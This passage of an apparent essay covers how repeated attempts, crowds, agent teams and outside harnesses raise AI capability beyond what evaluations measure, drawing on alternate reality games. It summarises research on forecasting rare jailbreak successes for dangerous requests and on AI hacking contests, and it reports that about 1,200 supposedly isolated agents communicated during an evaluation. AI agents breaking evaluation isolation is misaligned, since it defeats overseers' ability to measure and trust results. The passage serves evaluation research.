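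Nearly all of this correlation came from differences in difficulty between problems. Bay and Yearick checked five sessions in which the same small model had made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems. After they adjusted for how hard each problem was, the correlation between attempts in the same session was about 0.0007. Repeated runs of one model on one prompt are therefore close to independent, but they all have the same chance of success.

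Each new person in a crowd may bring a skill the others lack. Suppose one person in 1,000 can solve a puzzle at sight and nobody else can solve it at all. If 10,000 people try it once each, someone will almost certainly solve it, but if one randomly chosen person tries it 10,000 times, the chance of success is still one in 1,000. Many users sending the same request to one model are like that one person trying repeatedly. They become more like a crowd when they ask in different ways or use different models.

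Different models may add less variety than you would expect from their number. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement of nine models that judged other models' answers. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, and the nine together were worth about two independent votes.

### Problems that any model has ever solved

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, provides newer evidence on how far repetition and variety can go. Its answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are unlikely. (Guessing is easier on some other benchmarks, and some of the tiny Pythia-160M's successes in the table above may have been luck.) In October 2025 the best result on a single run of its first three tiers was 29%. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, asked in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) how many of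 the 290 problems any model had solved on any run.

Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the whole problem set 32 times. One run solved 29% of the problems, and all 32 together solved 46%. Doubling from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, but doubling from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. It estimated that the share solved would level off below 50% with further runs.

As a check, Epoch AI picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave the model another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed. This rules out a large stock of problems that GPT-5 could solve one time in 20, but it doesn't rule out problems that the model could solve much more rarely. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024, and the model would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of success. If all ten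 problems had been like that, all 1,000 attempts would still have failed more than a third of the time.

Adding every other run that Epoch AI had on file, from several developers' models, raised the total to 57%, about twice the score of the best single run. Of the 165 problems solved in any run, 140 were solved by at least two of the six groups of runs that Epoch AI compared. GPT-5's 32 runs contributed only one problem that no other group had solved, while ChatGPT Agent contributed 14. Epoch AI's explanation is that only ChatGPT Agent could search the web, so adding a new tool helped more than adding another model.

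Epoch AI guessed that repeating all these runs indefinitely would raise the total to 70% at most for the models of October 2025. By September 2026, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

The number of problems solved by at least one model so far can give some warning of what the next model will do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the benchmark's hardest tier, which has 48 problems. Each run solved six problems, but not the same six. Together they solved eight, and all models up to then had solved nine. The total had risen to 13 by the time GPT-5.2 Pro came out. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the new model solved 11 of those 13 in a single run, plus four that no model had solved before. Most of the problems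 it solved had therefore already been solved by earlier models, across different runs. An evaluator who looked only at the previous best single run, which scored 19%, would have been less prepared for the new model's 31%.

### From a small test to a deployment

A company that has made 16 attempts per task can't read directly from its results how many tasks the model would solve with 1,000 attempts at each, and testing more tasks may not help. Suppose a model gets one attempt at each of a million problems and solves 10% of them. It might have a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve practically all of them. Or it might always solve a tenth of the problems and never solve the others, in which case more attempts would not raise its score. The test results would look the same in both cases. A second attempt at each problem would distinguish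 these two cases, but other pairs of cases would still look alike.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a general version of this. With *n* attempts per problem, an evaluator can work out the coverage for any number of attempts up to *n*, but in general not beyond it, even with unlimited problems. Using the records of Brown and colleagues, they calculated what an evaluator with only 16 attempts per problem would have seen, and the range of failure rates at 1,000 attempts that would have been consistent with it. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest possible failure rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest.

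With 64 attempts, the range for one set of school mathematics problems shrank to almost nothing. The model had solved one problem 13 times in 10,000 and every other problem more than 20% of the time, and those attempts were enough to make this pattern clear. Evaluators can't count on such a convenient pattern. Forecasters can narrow the range by assuming a particular distribution of difficulty. Singh and Singh don't object to this, but they want forecasters to report how much of the forecast comes from the assumption.

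Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) made an assumption of this kind in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They tested whether a few hundred failed attempts to get dangerous information out of a model could predict the outcome of tens of thousands. Researchers normally learn only that an attempt failed, but this team also measured how close each one came to succeeding. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they could calculate the chance that a request would produce a specific harmful answer, even if that chance was far too small for them ever to see the answer.

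They had a model write 100,000 different requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests, they took the ten with the highest chance of success. They then assumed that the highest chance of success would rise in a regular way as the sample grew. If *Q*(*n*) is the chance of success that only one request in *n* exceeds, then −log *Q*(*n*) should shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

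Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of success (10⁻⁶) and the best in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 2.7 for the best request in 10,000 and 1.8 for the best in 100,000, or chances of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A request that works one time in 60 is a serious problem, and nothing close to it turned up in the small test.

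Jones and colleagues used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the best result from 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, and 72% of the time over a wider range of sample sizes. They underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to the whole sample underestimated it in 72%.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer if each request is sent once. Since every request has its own chance *pᵢ*, the formula for repeated attempts becomes

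1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *pₙ*)

This total could be high even when no single request was likely to work. Forecasts for as many as 500,000 requests, based on only 1,000, were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. A factor of 20 is a large error by most standards, but without such a forecast, an evaluator who saw only failures often has no estimate.

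The method has important limits. Both the small sample and the large one came from a model following one general instruction to write requests, so the attempts were similar to one another. Jones and colleagues point out that real adversaries adjust their requests when the first ones fail, and they did not study what happens when the people using a model differ from those who tested it. They also studied answers that the model could give but usually refused to. Their experiments don't settle whether the chances of success grow in the same regular way for a task at the edge of a model's ability.

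### Recognising a success

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt produces a correct answer, but the answer is useful only to someone who can tell that it is correct. Players of The Beast could usually tell. For example, they got a reply when they wrote to the right email address. Users can also check software by running its tests, and formal proofs by using a proof checker.

For ordinary mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues had no such check except the answer key they used to measure coverage. One of their models found a correct answer to 82.9% of the competition problems within 100 attempts at each, and to 98.4% within 10,000. They also tried to choose an answer without the key, either by taking the most common one or by using a second model to score them. With the same increase in attempts, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

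Bay and Yearick found much the same with a different small model. After 256 attempts, it had produced a correct answer to 88% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only 45%. They show that voting can even become less accurate with more attempts. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, the right one may win the vote by chance in a small sample, but it almost never will in a large one.

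The gap also appears in *ScaleDiag* (2026), which tested models that have to find the right place to click on a screen. Making eight attempts instead of one raised coverage by 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. But choosing the most central of the eight locations changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.3 percentage points, so nearly all of the gain was lost. The right location had often come up only once or twice in the eight attempts, so this rule discarded it as an outlier.

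Checking also takes time. At *p* = 0.001, a user has to check about 1,000 attempts for each success, which at a minute each is nearly 17 hours of work. A hacker can automate this by running each attack against a copy of the target and keeping whatever works. A novice trying to make a biological weapon would have to tell a correct set of laboratory instructions from hundreds of plausible wrong ones, or spend weeks and materials testing them. An expert who grades such attempts for an evaluation may therefore count successes that the novice would have thrown away.

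## How players pooled their work, and whether AI agents do the same

Even when a crowd includes every rare skill a puzzle requires, the people with those skills still have to combine what they know. If the 7,000 Cloudmakers had never communicated, a puzzle that required three skills, each found in one person in 2,000, would have needed a single player with all three. The chance that the group included such a player would have been less than one in a million. Communication also saves people from repeating one another's failures. But it takes time, and discussion can lead a group to abandon a right answer.

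Players of I Love Bees did much of this pooling in public. 42 Entertainment, which Lee and Stewart had founded, ran the game in 2004 to promote the video game *Halo 2*. As the game's lead community designer, McGonigal read the players' forums and chat rooms and reported their latest theories to the other designers. She so knew the players' work in detail, but she wrote her admiring account to argue that such games teach people to think collectively.

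### The 210 coordinates

An address that flashed up at the end of a *Halo 2* trailer led to an amateur beekeeper's website. Someone or something had apparently hacked the site, and a timer on it was counting down to August 24. Early in August, 210 pairs of GPS coordinates, each with a time of day, replaced the honey recipes. The times were three or four minutes apart and covered the twelve hours from sunrise to sunset on the Pacific coast. A second timer, labelled "Axons Go Hot", was counting down to the same date, but the site gave no instructions. (An axon is the fibre that carries signals away from a nerve cell.)

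Players came up with hundreds of explanations. One thought the three-minute gaps were Morse code dots and the four-minute gaps were dashes. Another wanted to find the shortest route through all the points, a classic problem in computer science. Others tried to make anagrams from the town names, or asked whether the numbers were positions in the sky. One player dropped the minus signs from the longitudes and found that all the points then fell in China.

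McGonigal follows one group of about 4,000 players, the Beekeepers, who wrote 2,850 forum posts about the puzzle. After proposing several hundred hypotheses, they divided the work into three discussion threads, and players joined the one that suited them. Players in the "literal" thread believed they should go to the places at the stated times. Those in the "relative" thread agreed that the places were real but looked for the answer in what stood nearby, such as a landmark or a street name. Those in the "numerical" thread treated the coordinates as data to decode.

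Players shared their results across threads. A player called Sherpa posted a spreadsheet of the coordinates, distances and addresses so that nobody would have to search 30 pages of discussion for them. Someone in the relative thread added two columns and noted how many of the points lay on a main street. Another player calculated that anything travelling from the first point to the second in the four minutes allowed would have to move at seven times the speed of sound. That ruled out a vehicle, at least for this pair of points, so others didn't have to pursue the idea.

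When the players ran out of things to look up online, they organised visits. People who lived near an unchecked point could now help without any skill at codebreaking. One player who had only been reading the forum offered to photograph the points near Kissimmee, Florida. The reports disagreed at first. In *The Puppet Master Problem* (2008), McGonigal recalls that different visitors thought the points marked Chinese restaurants, mailboxes, video game shops or public libraries.

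The right answer was payphones. A player noticed that many of the points were in shopping malls, shops and airports, and wondered whether they were the locations of public phones that would all ring on August 24. This fitted the story, in which the "hacker" was a damaged artificial intelligence called Melissa trying to find a voice. Other players went to look, and one found a row of payphones near a point outside a cinema. Another argued that the designers would not have given such precise coordinates just to supply numbers for a code.

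The players took more than two weeks to reach a consensus, but somebody seems to have proposed the correct solution very early. McGonigal's references number nearly every forum post she quotes, and the posts about the coordinates run from 52,332 to 58,518. The payphone suggestion is number 52,543, which puts it near the start if the forum numbered its posts in order of arrival, as such forums normally do. The Beekeepers then spent most of their time collecting evidence and considering alternatives, and they came close to discarding the answer. According to the literal thread's own statement of purpose, some players thought its theory had "pretty much been shot down", because some of the points were on private property and one was in a forest.

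The puzzle may therefore have lasted only a short while by the usual measure, solve time. But nobody could confirm the solution, because the phones would not ring before August 24. Players of The Beast usually got an immediate sign of success, but these players had to decide which guess to trust, and thousands of extra guesses made that harder. They also had little reason to hurry, since the designers' timer would have made them wait anyway.

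On the day, players turned up at nearly all of the 210 locations. Each phone rang at its appointed time, and a recorded voice asked a question about the story. Anyone who answered correctly heard 30 seconds of a radio play. If the designers spread the play's 30 pieces evenly, each piece went to seven phones, so the players could miss most of the calls and still collect everything. They got all 30 pieces and put them in order online.

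The players had come prepared for something much harder. They had built databases of one another's mobile numbers, stationed people at computers in case they needed research, and brought friends and family in case they had to put on a performance. They needed none of it that day, but the designers noticed the preparation.

### The relay mission

The payphone missions continued every Tuesday for twelve weeks. The designers wrote each one the night before, after McGonigal reported on the players' latest efforts, and they made the missions steadily harder. At Union Station in Washington, D.C., a dozen phones at first rang one after another, so the local team had time to walk between them, but by the end all twelve rang in the same second. Some calls came from a live actor, and according to MIT Technology Review, players had seconds to answer unexpected questions with information from people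 they had never met.

Late in the game, the designers set a task they doubted the players could complete. Shortly after sunrise, the actress who played Melissa began calling payphones on the East Coast. She asked whoever answered for something personal, such as a five-word phrase about something they were very good at. She then told them she would call another payphone somewhere in the world, perhaps as soon as an hour later, and whoever answered would have to repeat the phrase. She hung up without saying which payphone she would call.

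The designers planned to do this up to a dozen times during the day, with less and less time between the two calls, down to 15 seconds in the last round. They were fairly sure the players would fail before then, and had prepared several responses to failure to reward them for however far they got. According to McGonigal, the players never failed.

The players already had most of the information they needed. Their spreadsheets from earlier missions recorded who lived near which phones and how to contact those people. The game's website listed the day's phones and times. The players also knew which phones the actress had favoured for live calls. They used this to work out which phones were likely to ring next and who would probably be standing beside each one.

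An hour between calls would have given the players plenty of time to pass the phrase on, but fifteen seconds was too short to work out where the next call was going, look up a name and dial a number. So they sent each new phrase to everyone who might need it. A relay team online broadcast the phrase as soon as the first person had invented it, and hundreds of players at home phoned hundreds of players at payphones. Nearly all of those calls went to people whose payphones the actress never rang, but the group had enough people to make them anyway.

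McGonigal does not give the timing of each round, and she helped design the mission whose success she describes. Even so, the underestimation is striking because the designers had watched the same players every day for months. They knew the players as individuals and as a crowd, but seem not to have allowed for what the spreadsheets and contact lists would make possible. If they had set the same task on August 24, the players would have had no history of live calls to learn from and would probably have failed at the shorter intervals. Testers may underestimate AI agents for a similar reason if the agents start with no records of earlier work.

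### Guides that the designers used

The players' records were so good that the designers came to rely on them. During The Beast, the Cloudmakers kept an encyclopaedia of the game called the Trail. Stewart told Game Developer that his team was too busy to make lists of everything, so it used the Trail to check new material for consistency. Players also caught the designers' mistakes. When the team accidentally used the same stock photograph for two characters, players pointed it out at once, and the designers had to write a side story to explain the resemblance.

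Jim Stewartson, the technical director of I Love Bees, invented a programming language that the story's artificial intelligences used to communicate, and he scattered about 150 lines of it around the website without explanation. The players collected the lines, watched what happened on the site when each one appeared, and compiled a guide to the language on a wiki. They called the language Flea++, after a character called the Pious Flea and the real language C++.

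After a while Stewartson was writing new material with the players' guide open. He told McGonigal that he had not been sure the language made sense until the players put it together. In the final weeks he built a mission around the language. Hundreds of players emailed commands to a character, and Stewartson changed the website by hand as if a computer had carried them out. The players had to learn not to send commands that cancelled one another.

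A guide of this kind lets newcomers use what earlier players worked out. The first player to work out a command had to compare scattered fragments, but the next could read the answer in a minute. The first story wiki for I Love Bees had more than 1.1 million page views in two weeks, so many people who had no part in writing it must have used it. The size of a crowd is therefore a poor predictor of its speed, because the same number of people will be faster in the third month than in the first, especially on problems that resemble old ones.

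### Agent teams at equal cost

Developers can also make AI agents work in teams. One agent may plan the work and hand out parts of it, or several may answer a question separately and then debate it. Such a team often does better than one agent making one attempt. But it also uses more computing power, and the extra attempts would have helped even if the agents had not communicated.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how large the difference in cost can be. Suppose that *K* agents answer a question in *T* rounds, and that from the second round on, each agent reads the answers the others gave in the previous round. If *r* is the share of a single attempt's text that the model writes itself, as opposed to the question and instructions it reads, the debate costs as much as

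*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate attempts. With five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, that comes to 10 + 10 = 20. A fair test would therefore compare this debate with 20 separate attempts by one agent.

Even a much weaker comparison can reverse a result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses an experiment in which five agents debated questions from several benchmarks. On average, the debate was right more often than a single attempt (71.5% against 67.0%), but less often than a simple vote on the answers the agents gave before reading one another's (74.7%). Making five attempts raised the accuracy, and the discussion then lowered it by about three percentage points. Across nine published studies, teams scored about four points lower on average than single agents that had several attempts or a similar budget.

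Discussion can lower accuracy because agents abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. In a simple model, each round of discussion corrects a fraction *a* of the wrong agents and misleads a fraction *b* of the right ones. Accuracy then moves towards *a*/(*a* + *b*), whatever it was at the start. If *a* is 30% and *b* is 10%, it moves towards 75%. A team that starts with half its agents right improves to 60% after one round, but a team that starts at 90% falls to 84%. Real agents are presumably harder to mislead when most of the others are right, but this model has no such effect.

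There is also a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, point out that an agent's message is a kind of summary of what the agent has read and worked out. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material behind it. In the notation of information theory, if *Y* is the answer, *C* everything available to a single agent and *M* the messages made from it, then

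*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A single agent that made perfect use of all its material could therefore never do worse than a team working from messages. Models do not make perfect use of long or cluttered material, so Tran and Kiela expected teams to catch up when there was too much of it for one agent to handle well.

Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several facts in sequence. They gave teams and single agents the same budget of "thinking" tokens, the word fragments in which a model reasons before it answers. With 100 tokens, a debating team was right 37.0% of the time on average and a single agent 29.0%. With 500 tokens, the team was right 38.0% of the time and the single agent 39.0%. At every budget above the smallest, a single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with it. Tran and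 Kiela discount the result at 100 tokens because the models produced hardly any useful reasoning with so few.

Answering questions is a narrow test of teamwork, however. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) used tasks in which agents had to take many steps and react to what they found. They compared single agents with four types of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team, with the same tools and a matched computing budget. Depending on the type of team, agents worked separately, reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or had a coordinator and some direct discussion. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change with the best and worst type of team, so the +80.8% in the first row is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

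| Task | One agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information across websites | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Averaged over all the results, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied too much for the average to be very informative. Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent can read the news about a merger while another goes through company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. The Beekeepers' site visits divided in the same way, since players could look at different street corners without waiting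 for each other.

Each step of crafting in Minecraft depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents contributed only messages, which used part of the same fixed budget as the reasoning.

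Kim and colleagues also found that teams rarely helped on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The simple model of debate roughly predicts this, because a more accurate agent has more right answers that debate could change to wrong ones. The threshold correctly predicted 15 of 16 results on the software and command-line tasks. However, each of those results rested on only 20 tasks, and the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best. As single agents improve, the tasks where teams help will presumably get harder.

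In five of the six rows, the team whose agents worked separately did worst. This is compatible with the large gains in coverage from repeated attempts, because these teams had to deliver one finished result. The software only joined the agents' outputs, mistakes included, without a vote or any other way of picking the best.

Larger teams also exchange more messages. In the same experiments, a single agent took about seven turns per task on average, and a debating team of three took 26. Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine and found that the best size depended on the model and the type of team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in teams building web applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose again in larger teams. The I Love Bees players avoided some of this messaging by writing to shared pages, where thousands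 of people could read one entry and nobody had to reply.

All of these experiments are far smaller in scale than a released model's user base. They also fix the computing budget, at an average of about 4,800 tokens per attempt in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. This is the right way to test whether communication is a better use of computing power than more thinking or more attempts. But each new user adds to the total budget. Even if single agents do better on an equal budget, that is no reason to expect a thousand users with an agent each to achieve no more than one user.

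### When agents hold different information

In most of these comparisons, every agent could see the same material. In I Love Bees, players often received different material by design. Some pages loaded only for people in certain regions, and some clues went by email or phone to a single player out of hundreds of thousands. Other players could not have found the missing clue themselves, however many times they tried.

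Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a formal version of this distinction. If the agents' private material contains no information about the answer beyond what they all share, exchanging messages can't add any. Discussion may still help by giving the models more computing time, but so would longer thinking or more attempts. When the private material does bear on the answer, sharing it can make a large difference. Suppose three agents each see a different coin toss and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. Two agents who compare notes still have only a 50% chance of being right, while all three together can be certain.

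Agents that need to pool their information often fail to. HiddenBench, a set of tests by Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), gives each agent in a group some shared facts and a private clue, and the group must discuss them and decide. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) reports that groups were right 30.1% of the time across 15 models, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. *Consilience* (2026) reports that larger models and better reasoners were not reliably better at pooling. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with split information, a debate did worse than random guessing among the four options.

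The tests are a fair comparison with the games in one respect, because no agent can make up for a failure to share by trying again. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) observes that questioning the same agent repeatedly cannot bring together clues that different agents hold. The I Love Bees players dealt with this by publishing practically everything they found. Somebody with an odd email did not have to judge whether it was important, because thousands of others would look at it. AI groups also do better when a procedure makes agents disclose their facts before they decide. The low scores therefore seem to reflect how the agents talk to one another, which a developer may be able to change without changing the model.

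### A search by 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the results of a far larger team effort in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. About 950 agents running its model Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours, a total of nearly 20,000 hours, or about ten working years for one person. They found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

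Anthropic said its scientists had given the agents "only high-level direction". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, doubted this. The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes Mestre calling the result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. He did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

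If Mestre is right about the guidance, the search is evidence of what agents and experts can do together, and weaker evidence of what agents can do alone. Either way, it does not show how much the agents gained from communicating. A database search can be divided as easily as the visits to 210 street corners, so 950 agents that never exchanged a message might have found the same system if somebody had compared their results at the end. To find out, researchers would have to run the search with and without communication between the agents. The Copenhagen team's work also suggests that the discovery did not require 950 agents, though having that many may have made it much faster.

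Any such comparison assumes that the separate agents are actually isolated. METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated during an OpenAI evaluation in July, as Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Evaluators need to check for isolation before they treat the agents' results as independent.

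## Methods and tools that outsiders add to a model

In most of these experiments, a single research team chose the model's prompts, tools and harness. Once a company has released a model, anyone can change all of them. Comparing results for the same model before and after other people have worked on it is the cleanest way to measure what outsiders add. Published comparisons often don't isolate this effect, because people who improve on an old score may also be using a newer model.

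### Early gaps in security tests

Two early examples come from tests of hacking ability. InterCode-CTF is a benchmark of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver looks for a secret string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. According to Petrov and Volkov, its creators reported success rates of up to 40%, and their own team at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, later reached 92% after five weeks of work on elicitation. They attribute both figures to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the paper they cite for the 40% dates from 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. A better model may therefore account for part of the gain.

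Meta's CyberSecEval 2, from 2024, reported success rates of 5% on one category of test and 24% on another. Project Zero, a security team at Google, raised them to 100% and 76% with what Petrov and Volkov call straightforward changes to the agent.

In each case, a single outside team found what the first evaluators had missed, without help from a crowd. Petrov and Volkov also chose these cases because the gaps were large.

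### Palisade's contests

In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov wanted to learn what a crowd could get AI models to do. With Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, they held a 48-hour contest of 20 challenges for human teams and for AI agents working on their own. They offered $7,500 in prizes and chose challenges that an agent could complete on its own computer, so that AI teams could enter easily.

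The contest's organizers wanted AI to be able to solve about half of the challenges. To set the difficulty, they tested one of their own agents, React&Plan, on older challenges in a similar style. In the contest, four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges.

The agents also did well against people. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge, six of them agents and the rest human. The best agent came 20th, in the top 5% of registered teams and the top 13% of those that solved anything. The strongest human teams were as fast as the agents, which team members attributed to their long experience of such contests. Petrov and Volkov concluded that the agents' results highlighted "the power of crowdsourcing".

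| Agent | Built by | First contest (20 challenges) | Second contest (62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | A security start-up, in about 500 hours | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code | Palisade, from an off-the-shelf agent | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | A team from a frontier AI laboratory | 19 | – |
| Imperturbable | An individual, in 17 hours | 19 | – |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | – |
| Project S1ngularity | An individual entrant | 14 | – |
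| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 2 |
| Aider | Palisade | – | 3 |

The first contest is weak evidence for that conclusion. Palisade's own entry was one of the four agents that solved 19 challenges. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, with a prompt for this kind of challenge, and finished one place below CAI, the fastest of the four. The organisers would have recorded the same top score if no outsider had entered.

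Extra effort made no visible difference to scores either. The builder of Imperturbable spent 17 hours on it, mostly adjusting prompts, and scored the same as a start-up that had spent about 500 hours on its harness. The start-up may well have built a better agent as a result, but four agents solved nearly everything, so the contest was too easy to show any improvement.

The crowd was also small, with only five outside teams. Palisade invited nine security start-ups and none accepted, but one of the five teams was a start-up it had not invited.

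Some of the surprise arose because the organisers misjudged the difficulty. They aimed for React&Plan to solve about 10 challenges, but it solved 14. If it had an even chance at each challenge, it would have solved 14 or more only about 6% of the time, so the new challenges were probably easier for it than the old ones. The best agents beat the forecast by nine challenges. By this estimate, about four of the nine came from misjudged difficulty and the other five from agents better than React&Plan. Petrov and Volkov don't report which model each agent ran on, so those five may reflect better models as well as better harnesses.

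The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, began five days after the first ended and was much harder. More than 8,000 human teams registered, with over 18,000 players, and 3,994 of the teams solved at least one of the 62 challenges. CAI solved 20 and came 859th. Palisade entered three agents, and the best solved five.

One feature missing from Palisade's harness could account for nearly all of the apparent fourfold gain from an outsider's harness. About two thirds of the 62 challenges required the solver to interact with another machine, which Palisade had not designed its harness to do, so its agents could attempt only about 21. If CAI did equally well on both sorts of challenge, it solved about seven of those 21, while Palisade's Claude Code solved at most five.

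An evaluator who had only Palisade's results would still have reported that agents could solve 8% of the challenges, when another agent solved 32%. Results also varied in the first contest, where Palisade's own two agents scored 14 and 19 on identical tasks. The data support trying more than one harness, but they provide little evidence that outsiders would do better than an in-house team that had tried several.

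Contests can also overstate what a model can do. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) argues for using competitions to test AI, but describes how contestants exploit any flaw that helps their score. In one contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of the right answer, so contestants could read the answer from the files' timestamps. A hidden flag is harder to get by accident, but the builder of Imperturbable still had to adjust its prompts to stop the model from guessing flags from the theme of the challenge.

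### Harnesses built after release

In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to measure such gains on a common scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that people can apply to a finished model, such as better prompts, tools, harnesses and ways of choosing among several answers. For each technique, they estimated how much more computing power the developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. But each estimate applied to a particular benchmark, and a technique that helps with arithmetic may not help with programming.

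A later example comes from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In December 2025, only weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, confirmed a result from Poetiq, a small company that had built a harness around the model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own and 54% in the harness. The cost rose from about 81 cents a puzzle to about $31, so much of the gain may have come from extra computing rather than the harness's design.

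*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that takes cost into account. The researchers built a harness for proving theorems and ran other companies' models in it. They did the work at Meta, so they were outsiders to nearly all the models they used.

In their simple harness, h1, the model edits a file containing an unfinished proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. After each edit, Lean lists the errors and what remains to be proved. The model can also look things up in a library of known results or try out fragments. When it submits a proof, a separate program checks it against the original statement. If the proof fails, a model summarises the progress and the approaches that didn't work, and the prover starts again from the same file with that summary. This continues until a proof passes or the money runs out. The harness includes no instructions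 on how to break up the problem.

On PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American undergraduate competition, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 89.0% in h1 with one attempt at each. Goedel-Architect's creators, whose own system is much more elaborate, had tested the same model in a plain harness of their own, where it solved only 54.5% of a sample of 200 problems with 32 attempts at each. Moalla and colleagues argue that weak baselines like this make elaborate systems look more necessary than they are. Goedel-Architect itself, which divides a proof among several agents, needed four runs to solve 597 problems, while one run of h1 solved 598 at a somewhat lower cost.

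The number of attempts an evaluation allows is a poor guide to effort, because one attempt could be a single answer or four days of work. Some successful h1 attempts went through more than 1,000 rounds of summarising and starting again, and some took up to 95 hours.

The choice of harness can change which model looks more capable. On 100 of the Putnam problems, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier, simple harness called AxProverBase, but did better in h1, where both models had the same budget. Moalla and colleagues attribute this to more efficient use of tools and of stored text that the model had already processed.

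Outsiders can also do better than a model's own developer. On a sample of 100 research conjectures with known solutions, Google DeepMind's proving agent solved 66 with a limit of $100 per conjecture. h1, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 66 with a limit of $25 and 73 with a limit of $150. Moalla and colleagues infer that DeepMind's agent used the same model, but DeepMind had not named the model.

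Some successes came from mistakes in the test. On open problems, h1 found short disproofs of several statements because somebody had translated them into Lean incorrectly. The Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, for instance, lacked one of its conditions.

### Amateurs and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions scattered through his papers and letters. Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website in 2023 and added a comment section in August 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how amateurs then began solving some of them with AI models.

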